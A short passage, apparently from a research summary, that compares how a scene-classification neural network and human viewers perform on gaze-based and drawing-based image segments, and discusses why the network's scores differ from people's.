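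The network's task was harder than the people's because it had to choose among 365 classes, while they only had to accept or reject one label. It was also trained on complete photographs, so the segments' black surroundings were unlike its training images. These differences make its overall scores hard to compare with human accuracy, but they apply to all four kinds of segment, so they don't easily explain how the four kinds ranked.

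Image regions that overlap heavily can be about equally useful to people but not to a network. For objects, the gaze and drawing segments shared 0.60 of their area, and people did almost equally well with both, but the network did more than twice as well with the drawing segments. Müller and colleagues suggest that the scattered blobs of the gaze segments interfered with the network's classification, while people could ignore such differences as long as the relevant content was visible.
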